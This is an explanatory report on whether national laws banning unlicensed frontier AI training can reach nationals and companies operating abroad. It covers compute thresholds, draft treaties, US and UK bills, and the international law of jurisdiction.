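# Can national bans on unlicensed frontier AI training reach citizens, companies and subsidiaries abroad?

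## What is a ban on unlicensed frontier training, and why does its reach abroad matter?

A ban on unlicensed frontier training, or training ban for short, is a proposed national law that would forbid anyone to train the most powerful AI models without a government licence. No such law appears to be in force in any country. Its advocates are mostly researchers and campaigners who fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control, and they usually see it as a way for countries to carry out an international agreement. Each member state would promise the others that nobody under its authority will train such a model, then pass a statute (an implementing law) that binds companies and individuals. But an American engineer could fly to a country that has not joined the agreement, and an American company could rent computers there. Whether the ban would still apply to them depends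 on how far a state's law may reach its own citizens and companies abroad.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting those numbers until the model does its task well. The total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its day. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

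A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run. Lawmakers would rather regulate what a model can do, but Belfield points out that they often learn this only after training, and sometimes only after release. A developer can estimate compute from its own plans before training starts. The threshold also keeps the rule narrow. In 2024, Belfield expected it to apply to a handful of companies, once or twice a year each.

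Proposed compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP. Some openly available models exceed the upper threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft treaty in Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would apply from 10²⁷ FLOP.

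The choice of threshold determines how large a facility a developer would need abroad. A modern AI chip sustains roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a thousand chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under twelve days but would need more than thirty years to reach 10²⁷. Even a hundred thousand chips would need about four months to reach 10²⁷. A ban with a low threshold would therefore have to apply to people using many modest clusters overseas, whereas a high one would concern a few enormous sites that are hard to hide.

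Compute is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate as better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that a model equal to GPT-2, which may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, now costs about $73 to train. A fixed compute threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models each year unless someone lowers it.

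### From a licence to a single licensed developer

In the ordinary version of the ban, a developer must tell a regulator before starting a training run above the threshold. Belfield sketches how such a regime could grow in stages. Companies would first give notice of planned runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators already prepare. Eventually the regulator would approve or refuse each run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Audits of large data centres would catch developers who skipped the procedure, and a company that refused oversight could lose the right to assemble large numbers of advanced chips.

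A stricter version grants the licence to one body only. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a joint facility of many states that alone could train models above a set amount of compute, with a moratorium for everyone else in the signatory countries. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as able as people across most kinds of work.) Forethought's note describes a looser version modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that once ran much of the world's satellite communications. Nine founding states, led by the United States with 52 per cent of the votes, would fund the project and contract the work out to AI companies. In the note's summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but its draft treaty would allow outside runs above 10²⁷ FLOP with the project's approval and oversight. Other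 designs, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews, set different rules at different thresholds. One, by Bilge, reserves runs above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and bans runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for everybody.

Giving one international developer the exclusive right to train frontier models would leave fewer options for anyone who wants to train elsewhere. Under an ordinary licensing system, an American company with a site in a non-member state could at least apply for permission. Under a strict monopoly, it could only join the project, stop training, or leave the United States. Hausenloy and colleagues anticipate a smaller version of this problem among the consortium's own scientists, who would sign non-compete clauses barring them from similar AI work after they leave.

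### The relocation problem

A treaty binds the states that join it and, as a general rule of international law, creates no duties for a state that has not consented. Under the MAGIC proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, signatories would require cloud-computing companies to block oversized training runs "within their national jurisdictions" and would refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states outside the treaty. Neither measure regulates what an individual engineer or a parent company may do in a country that has not joined. The proposal explicitly leaves the legislative detail to others.

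Leahy and Alfour write for ControlAI, a group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humanity as a whole. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they argue that if the United States alone stopped the building of data centres, American companies could move development to places such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or China. Their evidence that a company would do so is thin. It is mainly a *New Yorker* account of early talk at OpenAI about starting a bidding war between governments, which concerns a sale more than a move. Their evidence that researchers would move is stronger, since several from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have already joined Chinese technology companies or helped to found Chinese start-ups.

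Leahy and Alfour add that stopping American companies worldwide would not be enough, because Chinese companies would carry on. A law that binds only a member state's own people and companies can stop them from building or funding a frontier model abroad, but it can't stop a rival programme that a non-member state staffs and funds by itself. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

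The value of the narrower aim depends on how much a foreign programme would rely on outsiders. In a November 2025 post, MIRI suggests that it would rely on them heavily, because few people can advance frontier AI and even a small number of emigrants would disproportionately strengthen a non-member state's programme. MIRI would therefore prohibit people and firms from assisting such programmes wherever they go, on pain of arrest, but it relies more on controlling hardware. A state without large stocks of advanced chips cannot finish a frontier run in reasonable time, whoever moves there, and MIRI's proposed coalition would control nearly all chip production. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, goes further and would build caps on computation into the chips, so that the limit applies wherever the chips are used. If these controls worked perfectly, the engineers' nationality would matter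 little. The controls would be weakest against a non-member state that already hosts large clusters when the agreement starts.

### How much frontier computing stands abroad

About 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing was in the United States in 2025, compared with 14 per cent in China and under 5 per cent in the European Union, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). American companies also own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

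A legislator would also want to know what share of American-owned computing lies outside American territory, but no public dataset appears to give that figure. Subtracting one of the published shares from the other would not give it, because they come from different data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sorts chips by owner, with the caution that a company headquartered in one country may build data centres in another.

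The developers rent most of their computing. Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all of theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. For a developer that rents, moving a training run abroad can mean signing a new contract, provided that someone has already built the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a site typically takes 22 months from project approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

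By the Carnegie paper's estimate, all the major AI data centres publicly reported across Europe have less computing power combined than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. A European company that wanted to train a frontier model would probably have to rent computing power overseas, quite possibly from an American provider. A European ban that covered only domestic training would therefore not apply where such a company would be most likely to train.

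The largest test case is in Abu Dhabi, where American and Emirati companies are building a campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. In January the Emirati AI minister said that the Stargate UAE data centre there would cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Officials expect the first 500 megawatts before the end of 2026 (Zawya, 2026, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*). That would equal about a quarter of the power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The full campus would match the power that Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might need in 2030. A run of that size would be far above every threshold in the proposals.

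Frontier training can move abroad even if nobody is trying to evade a ban. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists slow grid connections, local moratoriums on data centres and Gulf investment among the reasons construction is moving out of the United States. It also notes that training depends far less on location than answering users' queries does. War can discourage companies from building abroad. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East.

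### Whom a state might try to reach

Suppose an American company sets up a subsidiary in a non-member state, and the subsidiary begins a training run above the threshold without a licence. The United States could direct its law at several people, whose ties to the country vary widely.

Some of the engineers are American citizens, and they remain so however long they live abroad. Others are foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. Many American statutes use the term "US person" for both groups and for companies organised in the country, though each statute has its own definition. The parent company is American because it was formed under American law, and its board approved the budget, probably in the United States.

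The subsidiary is harder to reach because it is formed under the host state's law. That makes it a separate legal person and, in the usual view, a national of the host state, even if the parent owns every share and appoints every director. Investors may have no say over the training and usually cannot cut it off. The company that sold the chips and the cloud company that rents them out can cut it off, though they may never have seen the training plan.

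### Three kinds of jurisdiction and five grounds for making law

Lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make laws about conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of the state's courts to try cases about that conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance by arrest, seizure or inspection.

A state may be able to make laws about conduct abroad and try people for breaking them, but be unable to enforce those laws there. Congress could make it a crime for an American to take part in the subsidiary's training run, and an American court could try her once she was before it. American agents could not enter the data centre and switch off the machines, because a state may not use its police powers on another's territory without consent. They could arrest her when she came home, or seize the parent's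 assets in the United States. The host state has power over the data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count this among the advantages of hosting, because a government can more easily inspect and regulate a company that has invested capital in its territory.

A state therefore enforces its laws mostly at home, but it can make laws that reach further if it has an accepted ground. The table lists the five usual grounds and how each would likely apply to the imagined training run. The last column is inferred from general principles, because no court appears to have applied any of these grounds to AI training.

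| Ground | What it covers | Bearing on the offshore run |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct inside the state's borders, whoever does it | Covers what the parent does at home, such as approving the budget |
| Effects | Conduct abroad that causes substantial harm at home | Open to dispute while the model has harmed nobody |
| Nationality | The state's own citizens and companies, wherever they act | Covers the American engineers and the parent, but probably not the subsidiary |
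| Protection of the state | Acts abroad, even by foreigners, against its security or basic functions, such as forging its currency | Needs an argument that the training itself threatens national security |
| Universal jurisdiction | A few grave crimes, such as piracy, that any state may punish | No treaty or settled custom puts AI training among them |

Some lists add a sixth ground, the nationality of the victim, which has little bearing on a crime that consists of running computers. The grounds overlap, so two states can both have valid claims over the same person. The American engineer in the subsidiary's control room is subject to the host state's law because she is there and to US law because she is American, and the host state may have invited her to do the work that the United States forbids.

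## What do current bills and draft treaties say about training abroad?

Few of the bills and draft treaties that would restrict advanced AI development directly address citizens or companies that train models abroad. A British bill excludes conduct that takes place wholly abroad. The leading American bill is worded broadly enough to cover anyone, but its sponsors plan to address foreign development through diplomacy and export controls. Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI work with China expressly covers Americans abroad, but it is not specifically about frontier training. Whether the frontier AI laws already enacted apply to a company depends mostly on where it sells or runs its model.

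### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced this bill as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026), the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. A thousand modern chips could perform that many operations in about four months, so a company could cross the threshold abroad without a giant site.

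The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on every system above the compute threshold until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that companies would then need a federal charter to build advanced AI. They would also need federal approval before each release, which would make the system close to a licensing system for frontier training.

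Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the proposed law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction.

Sanders and Casar write in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligence. Read literally, this covers both an American engineer in Abu Dhabi and a French engineer in Paris, though the sponsors probably did not mean to include the latter. For other countries, the summary relies on international agreements, coordination with allies and policies such as export controls. A new department would have to work with the State Department on agreements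 to ban superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement.

The summary does not mention Americans who train a model in another country. That suggests the sponsors see foreign development mainly as a diplomatic problem, but the full text could still extend the ban to US nationals abroad through a definition of "person" or a clause on jurisdiction. A one-page summary could easily omit either. If the full text has neither, a court would have to interpret the bill's general wording, and American courts presume that such wording applies only within the United States.

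Even a ban confined to the United States would affect some offshore projects. Tom's Guide lists acquiring and distributing superintelligence among the prohibited acts, so a company that built such a system through a foreign subsidiary could not lawfully bring it into the United States. The charter might matter more in practice, because the department could perhaps refuse one to any company whose affiliates train without approval elsewhere, putting its whole American AI business at risk. This is an inference from how charters work, and the sponsors' summary includes no such condition.

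Sanders's earlier Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, took a different approach to foreign countries. It would stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed safety, labour and environmental laws. It would also restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The export restriction would give potential host states a reason to pass their own rules, and it would affect foreign subsidiaries and rivals as much as American companies. It would do little about chips that had already left the United States.

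### The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI, the campaign group for which Leahy and Alfour wrote, drafted a bill for the United Kingdom with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. The clauses below come from the text ControlAI published beforehand, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the version before Parliament may differ in detail.

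The draft would make it a crime to engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or facilitate its development, and also to recklessly risk doing so. It defines such a system by its ability to seriously damage British security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. It does not use a compute threshold to define its main offence. An individual could receive a life sentence, and a company could pay £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

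Section 38 limits these offences to activities "carried out in the United Kingdom". Under section 38(4), nobody is guilty "solely by reason of activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". The draft makes no exception for British citizens or British companies. A British engineer who moved to Abu Dhabi, joined an Emirati company and helped build a superintelligent system there would therefore commit no offence under the draft.

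But the draft can cover training even when the computers are abroad. An activity counts as British if "a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" happens in the United Kingdom. If a team in London designs a model, writes the code and starts the run on rented servers in Norway, a prosecutor could argue that a substantial part of the technical steps took place in Britain. The draft also applies to people overseas who direct, control or materially influence work in Britain, whatever their nationality, so a director in Toronto could be liable for a project in Manchester.

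A British parent company with a foreign subsidiary is a harder case. Suppose its board meets in London and approves the budget for a training run in the UAE. Under the draft, courts may consider funding decisions only when deciding whether someone directed activities *in the United Kingdom*, so the board's approval is not enough on its own to bring the Emirati run under the law.

A prosecutor could also argue that planning and approval in London made up a substantial part of the organisational steps. They could add that the parent committed its own offence, because the draft forbids activities designed to facilitate the development of superintelligence and does not require the resulting system to be in Britain. The parent could reply that the law's stated purpose is to prevent development "within the United Kingdom". The facilitation argument seems stronger than the one about organisational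 steps, since the parent's own acts would have taken place in London, but no court has considered this wording.

The draft extends to the whole of the United Kingdom, which does not include Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man or overseas territories such as Bermuda. Training in those places would therefore count as training abroad.

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would require the government to report to Parliament each year on "cross-border enforcement and evasion risks" and to prepare plans for a superintelligent system built outside the country, so its drafters clearly expected some developers to move. The government would also have to seek a worldwide prohibition, with measures to induce other states to join. The draft describes domestic prohibition as "a first step toward an international agreement". It therefore leaves the case of a UK engineer working in Abu Dhabi to the treaty, but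 does not require the treaty to bind nationals abroad.

The bill has not become law. British bills from individual MPs seldom do unless the government makes time for them.

### What "within its jurisdiction" could mean

MIRI has published a draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under Article IV of the treaty, each state would promise not to conduct training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct training runs" of that size. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training (further training of an existing model). A thousand modern chips could reach that limit in about 28 hours.

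The treaty's effect on citizens abroad depends largely on the word "jurisdiction", which the draft does not explain. Article II of *If Anyone Builds It* defines sixteen terms, including "training run" and "AI chips", but not "jurisdiction" or "entity". Neither article mentions nationals, so a duty to regulate them would have to come from the word "jurisdiction" or from another part of the treaty.

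On a narrow, territorial reading, an entity is within a state's jurisdiction only when it is in the state's territory, or perhaps in another place the state controls. Human rights law offers some support for this reading. The European Convention on Human Rights requires member states to protect everyone "within their jurisdiction". In the 2001 *Banković* case, about NATO's bombing of Belgrade, the European Court of Human Rights held that this phrase was essentially territorial. The court has since recognised more exceptions, such as areas that a state's army controls abroad. The comparison is imperfect because the Convention concerns whom a state must protect, while the AI treaty concerns whom it must restrain.

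The article's enforcement duty also gives some support to the territorial reading. A state that discovers a training run above the limit must report it to the treaty's international agency and halt it. A state can use its own police to halt a run at home but not in a country that refuses consent, although it could order a parent company to stop paying for the run.

On a wide reading, a state's jurisdiction covers everyone it may make law for, including its citizens and companies abroad. The treaty's purpose favours this reading, because its drafters want to prevent superintelligence and the danger they fear does not depend on where the computers are. MIRI's November 2025 post, which proposes forbidding people and firms from assisting foreign programmes wherever they go, suggests the same intention. But a post by the drafters would carry limited weight once governments had negotiated the text,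 and a state that wanted a lighter duty could argue that the drafters should have named nationals if they meant to include them. Some weapons treaties have a separate clause on nationals.

The wording of Article IV also allows a result between the two readings, because "within its jurisdiction" describes the entity and the article does not limit where the entity trains. Even on the territorial reading, the United States would arguably have to stop a California company from training on rented computers in the UAE, because the company itself is in American territory. That argument does not cover an American engineer who has moved to Abu Dhabi, because only her nationality connects her to the United States, and a single person may not count as an "entity". A subsidiary formed under Emirati law would probably fall outside both readings unless the treaty treated the parent's control as a form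 of jurisdiction.

This ambiguity could cause disputes between members. A government that adopted the territorial reading could believe it had met its obligations while its citizens worked on a frontier project overseas, and another member might regard that as a breach. No government appears to have taken up the draft for negotiation, so a few added words could still settle the point.

### Hawley's bill on AI work with China

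Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* as S. 321 on 29 January 2025. It is the clearest of these texts about people and companies abroad. It would bar a "United States person" from intentionally conducting AI research or development within China, or for or with a Chinese "entity of concern", a term that includes Chinese universities, research laboratories, companies and government bodies.

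Hawley's bill bases its definition of a US person on an older statute that covers citizens, permanent residents and organisations formed under American law. It adds certain people whom immigration law protects from job discrimination, including citizens and refugees, "wherever located or employed". The bill joins this group to permanent residents with the word "and", so a literal reader could conclude that a person must belong to both groups. This would probably make little difference to citizens, because the older definition already covers them and the bill names China as a place where the conduct is illegal.

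The bill also applies to foreign subsidiaries, because its definition of a US person includes any "person or corporation controlled by" another US person. It takes its definition of control from the rules the government uses to screen foreign investment in American businesses. Under those rules, an owner with the power to decide important matters can control a company without holding a majority of its shares. An American company's subsidiary in Dubai would be a US person under the bill, although most countries would regard it as Emirati.

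Some of the bill's prohibitions have no geographic limit. An American developing AI in Abu Dhabi would break the law if the work were for a Chinese company, but not if it were for an Emirati company with no Chinese partner. So the bill would not address most of the relocation problem, including the hypothetical subsidiary in a non-member state. It also has no compute threshold, and its definition of AI includes any software that uses computation to help make decisions, which arguably covers a spreadsheet.

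A company that broke the research ban could be fined up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Violators would also lose federal licences, contracts and grants. The government could sue for three times its losses in any district where the person "resides, is found, or has an agent". The bill would add the offence to the list of serious crimes for which the government can deport a non-citizen. The research ban carries no prison sentence. These penalties mostly depend on something the violator has, or wants, in the United States, so an engineer who had emigrated for good and had no American assets would have less to fear from them than one who hoped to come home.

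### Market access as an alternative to nationality

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A company could train its model in the UAE with Emirati staff and still fall under the Act when it sold the model in Germany. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. Providers outside the EU generally must appoint a representative there. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

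The nationality of the engineers or the parent company makes no difference to these duties. A French company that trained a model in the UAE and sold it only there would fall outside them. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, even inside the EU. It sets conditions for selling a frontier model but does not require a licence to train one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition doesn't mention where the training happened. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. California can apply it fairly easily to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco.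 Applying it to a company with no office or customers in the state would raise constitutional doubts, because American states have limited power over conduct elsewhere.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would apply to a foreign-trained model once New Yorkers could use it. Later amendments brought the duties closer to California's, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires a licence for frontier training.

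Member states could also enforce a training ban through market access, by refusing to admit any model whose developer had crossed the compute threshold without a licence, wherever the training took place. This would affect a foreign subsidiary as much as its parent, whatever the subsidiary's nationality. It would also discourage foreign rivals with no American staff, whom a law based on nationality cannot reach. If the United States and the EU both took part, an unlicensed developer would lose access to many of its most valuable customers.

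Controlling market access works best against companies that need revenue. It would do much less against a government that wanted the model for its own army, or a wealthy investor willing to wait. It also takes effect late, because a dangerous system could escape control during training or internal use, before anyone offers it for sale. Market access rules are therefore a useful addition to rules on nationals, but they could not replace a ban on the training itself.

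### The American bills after the November elections

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was still in committee in November, and Hawley's bill has not become law either. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where the bills would get new numbers and their wording could change, including any clause on conduct abroad.

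Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sanders and Casar had said their bill to ban AI superintelligence should be a top priority if this happened, Common Dreams reported in September (*Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence on the Democratic agenda from the first day.

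The bill's prospects have improved, because its sponsors' party will control the committees that decide whether it gets a hearing. It still seems unlikely to become law soon. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if they all supported the bill, which is far from clear. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. Democrats are well short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto.

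Other AI bills may move sooner. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government intervene when a model poses catastrophic risk. Her new version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the bill, according to Lau and colleagues, so stricter rules in California and New York could remain in force.

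Congress may still add chip export provisions to its annual defence bill before January, and House leaders of both parties support this. One candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues. It would not stop an American from going to work for a foreign developer.

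## Does international law let a state govern its nationals in another country?

International law would allow the United States to forbid Americans from working for frontier AI developers abroad. A state may make laws for its own citizens wherever they live, a principle governments have long accepted and few seriously dispute. Such a ban would be more open to dispute if the host state had invited the work, or if the worker were a permanent resident or former citizen. A state would have a much weaker legal basis for applying its ban to foreigners abroad.

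### Treaties and the states outside them

Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for outside states. Article 35 adds that an outside state takes on a duty only by expressly accepting it in writing. The principle is older than the Convention. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, wrote that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will", as expressed in treaties and accepted custom. If the United States, Britain and France agreed to ban unlicensed frontier training, the UAE would have no duty to ban it too, close a data centre or report what happened inside one.

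A treaty member that forbids its own citizens to train models in the UAE imposes no duty on the UAE. An American engineer working there, for example, would owe her duty to the United States under an American statute. The treaty only commits the United States to pass that statute, which Congress could pass without any treaty. The UAE might lose an engineer it wanted, but article 34 does not protect states outside a treaty from its practical effects.

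Earlier promises to the host state could be a greater obstacle. Suppose the United States had already agreed by treaty to let American engineers work on Emirati AI projects. Under article 30 of the Vienna Convention, that promise to the UAE would still bind the United States after it joined a stricter agreement with other countries. It would then have to renegotiate or break one of the two treaties. A government planning to join a training ban would need to check its technology and investment agreements with likely host states.

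### The *Lotus* judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish coal ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas near Lesbos, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A criminal court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France protested, and the two governments asked the Permanent Court whether Turkey had broken international law by prosecuting him.

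France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The majority held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it, but that within its own territory a state has wide discretion to apply its laws to things people did elsewhere. Turkish police could therefore arrest Demons in Constantinople for what he had done at sea, though they could not have arrested him in Marseille.

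Loder, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, objected to the idea that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, considers it unclear whether a state needs a recognised ground or only the absence of a prohibition, but says it must be able to show a sufficient link with whatever it regulates. Treaties made after Loder's dissent reversed the outcome for collisions at sea, so that generally only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own state may prosecute.

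This disagreement hardly matters when a state regulates its own nationals. Demons's case was difficult because he was a foreigner in Turkey. The Permanent Court of International Justice noted that even the stricter theory, which confines criminal law to a state's own territory unless a special rule extends it, makes an exception for nationals abroad. Either theory would allow a US ban on frontier training by Americans in Abu Dhabi.

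### Harry Blackmer's fines

Harry Blackmer, an American, moved to Paris in 1924. Prosecutors wanted him as a witness in a criminal trial connected with the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. In 1926 Congress passed a law that allowed courts to summon citizens from abroad. An American consul served Blackmer with two subpoenas in France, and the law required the consul to offer his travel expenses. When Blackmer did not come, the trial court ordered the seizure of his property in the United States and fined him $30,000 for each subpoena.

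In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both fines. Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that Blackmer, as a citizen, still owed allegiance to the United States and had to obey any of its laws that applied to him abroad. Hughes saw no question of international law in this. A footnote quotes a standard treatise for the rule that the law of nations allows a state to exercise jurisdiction over its subjects while they live or travel elsewhere. Hughes also found no infringement of France's rights, because the consul had only told a citizen what the citizen's government required.

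The judgment clearly supports a law that penalises citizens for conduct abroad and collects the penalty from their property at home. It gives less guidance on a conflict with the host state, because France had little stake in whether Blackmer stayed in Paris. The UAE would care a great deal whether American engineers finished a training run. The judgment is also a national court's ruling on its own government's powers, so other states need not follow it.

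### How widely states accept the rule

Section 410 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law (2018) recognises that a state may make laws governing its nationals' conduct outside its territory. The Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Its Restatements do not bind courts, but American judges often rely on them.

Section 407 sets a more general test, which requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates. Nationality is one of the usual connections. In *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, Ryngaert (2021) criticizes the drafters for not defining the term. He doubts that a dollar payment through an American bank is enough to give the United States jurisdiction. If he is right, a foreign company would not come under an American training ban merely because it paid for its chips in dollars,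 but an American engineer's citizenship is a much stronger link.

The United Nations International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that helps codify international law, called the nationality principle "well-established" in a 2006 study of extraterritorial jurisdiction. Common law countries such as Britain and the United States have tended to prosecute their citizens only for very serious crimes abroad, such as treason, murder or bigamy. According to the study, these countries have never protested when others claimed wider jurisdiction over their own nationals.

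That silence is good evidence of a customary rule, because governments do protest when they think a state has gone too far. In 1982 the European Community objected to American controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union, partly because they regulated companies that were not American. (Whether a company's nationality should follow its owners is a separate dispute about subsidiaries.)

The Commission's study is not binding. A United Nations document from the same year describes it as a syllabus for a topic the Commission might take up later. The Commission does not appear to have drafted rules on the subject since.

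### When the host state permits or requires the training

If the UAE merely permits frontier training, an American engineer there can obey both countries' laws by not taking part. The laws would conflict if the host state required her to do the work, for example by forbidding key staff to leave a national AI project. Oxman notes that because of such conflicts, some lawyers argue that the host state's law should generally come first. International law has no settled rule giving it priority.

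The American Law Institute's 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* made every ground of jurisdiction, including nationality, subject to a test of reasonableness. A court would consider factors such as the person's ties to each state, the importance of the regulation and the other state's interest in the activity. The 2018 version treats reasonableness only as a principle that American courts may use to interpret statutes. It concludes that customary international law does not require such a test, because states do not consistently weigh one another's interests in this way.

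Ryngaert also found little support in customary law for a reasonableness test. His only examples were a German merger decision from 1982 and a US Supreme Court antitrust judgment from 2004, and the European Court of Justice declined to apply such a test in 1988. But he argues that general principles of international law, such as proportionality and the ban on abusing rights, can still require states to act reasonably. He also warns that a purely American test would favour American interests.

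A narrow training ban would probably pass even the stricter test, because citizenship is a strong tie and an AI system that escaped control could harm people far from where it was trained. The host state could object that it had invested billions and that few countries regulate training. That objection would be stronger if the ban applied from 10²⁴ FLOP than if it applied from 10²⁷. The ban would also be easier to defend if Americans abroad could actually obtain a licence.

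Some countries limit their power over nationals abroad more than international law requires. Under section 7 of Germany's criminal code, German law generally covers a German's offence abroad only if the act is also a crime where it took place. A German training ban that relied on this section would not apply to a German who trained a model in a country where the training was legal. To cover that training, parliament would have to add the offence to the code's list of exceptions or write a separate rule. France applies the same condition to its middle category of offences but not to the most serious crimes.

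### Dual nationals, residents and former citizens

Each state may treat a dual national as its own citizen, a rule set out in a 1930 Hague convention on nationality. An engineer who is both American and Emirati would have to obey both countries' laws, so taking Emirati citizenship would not by itself release her from an American ban. This could matter because since 2021 the UAE has let selected scientists and other specialists become citizens while keeping their original nationality.

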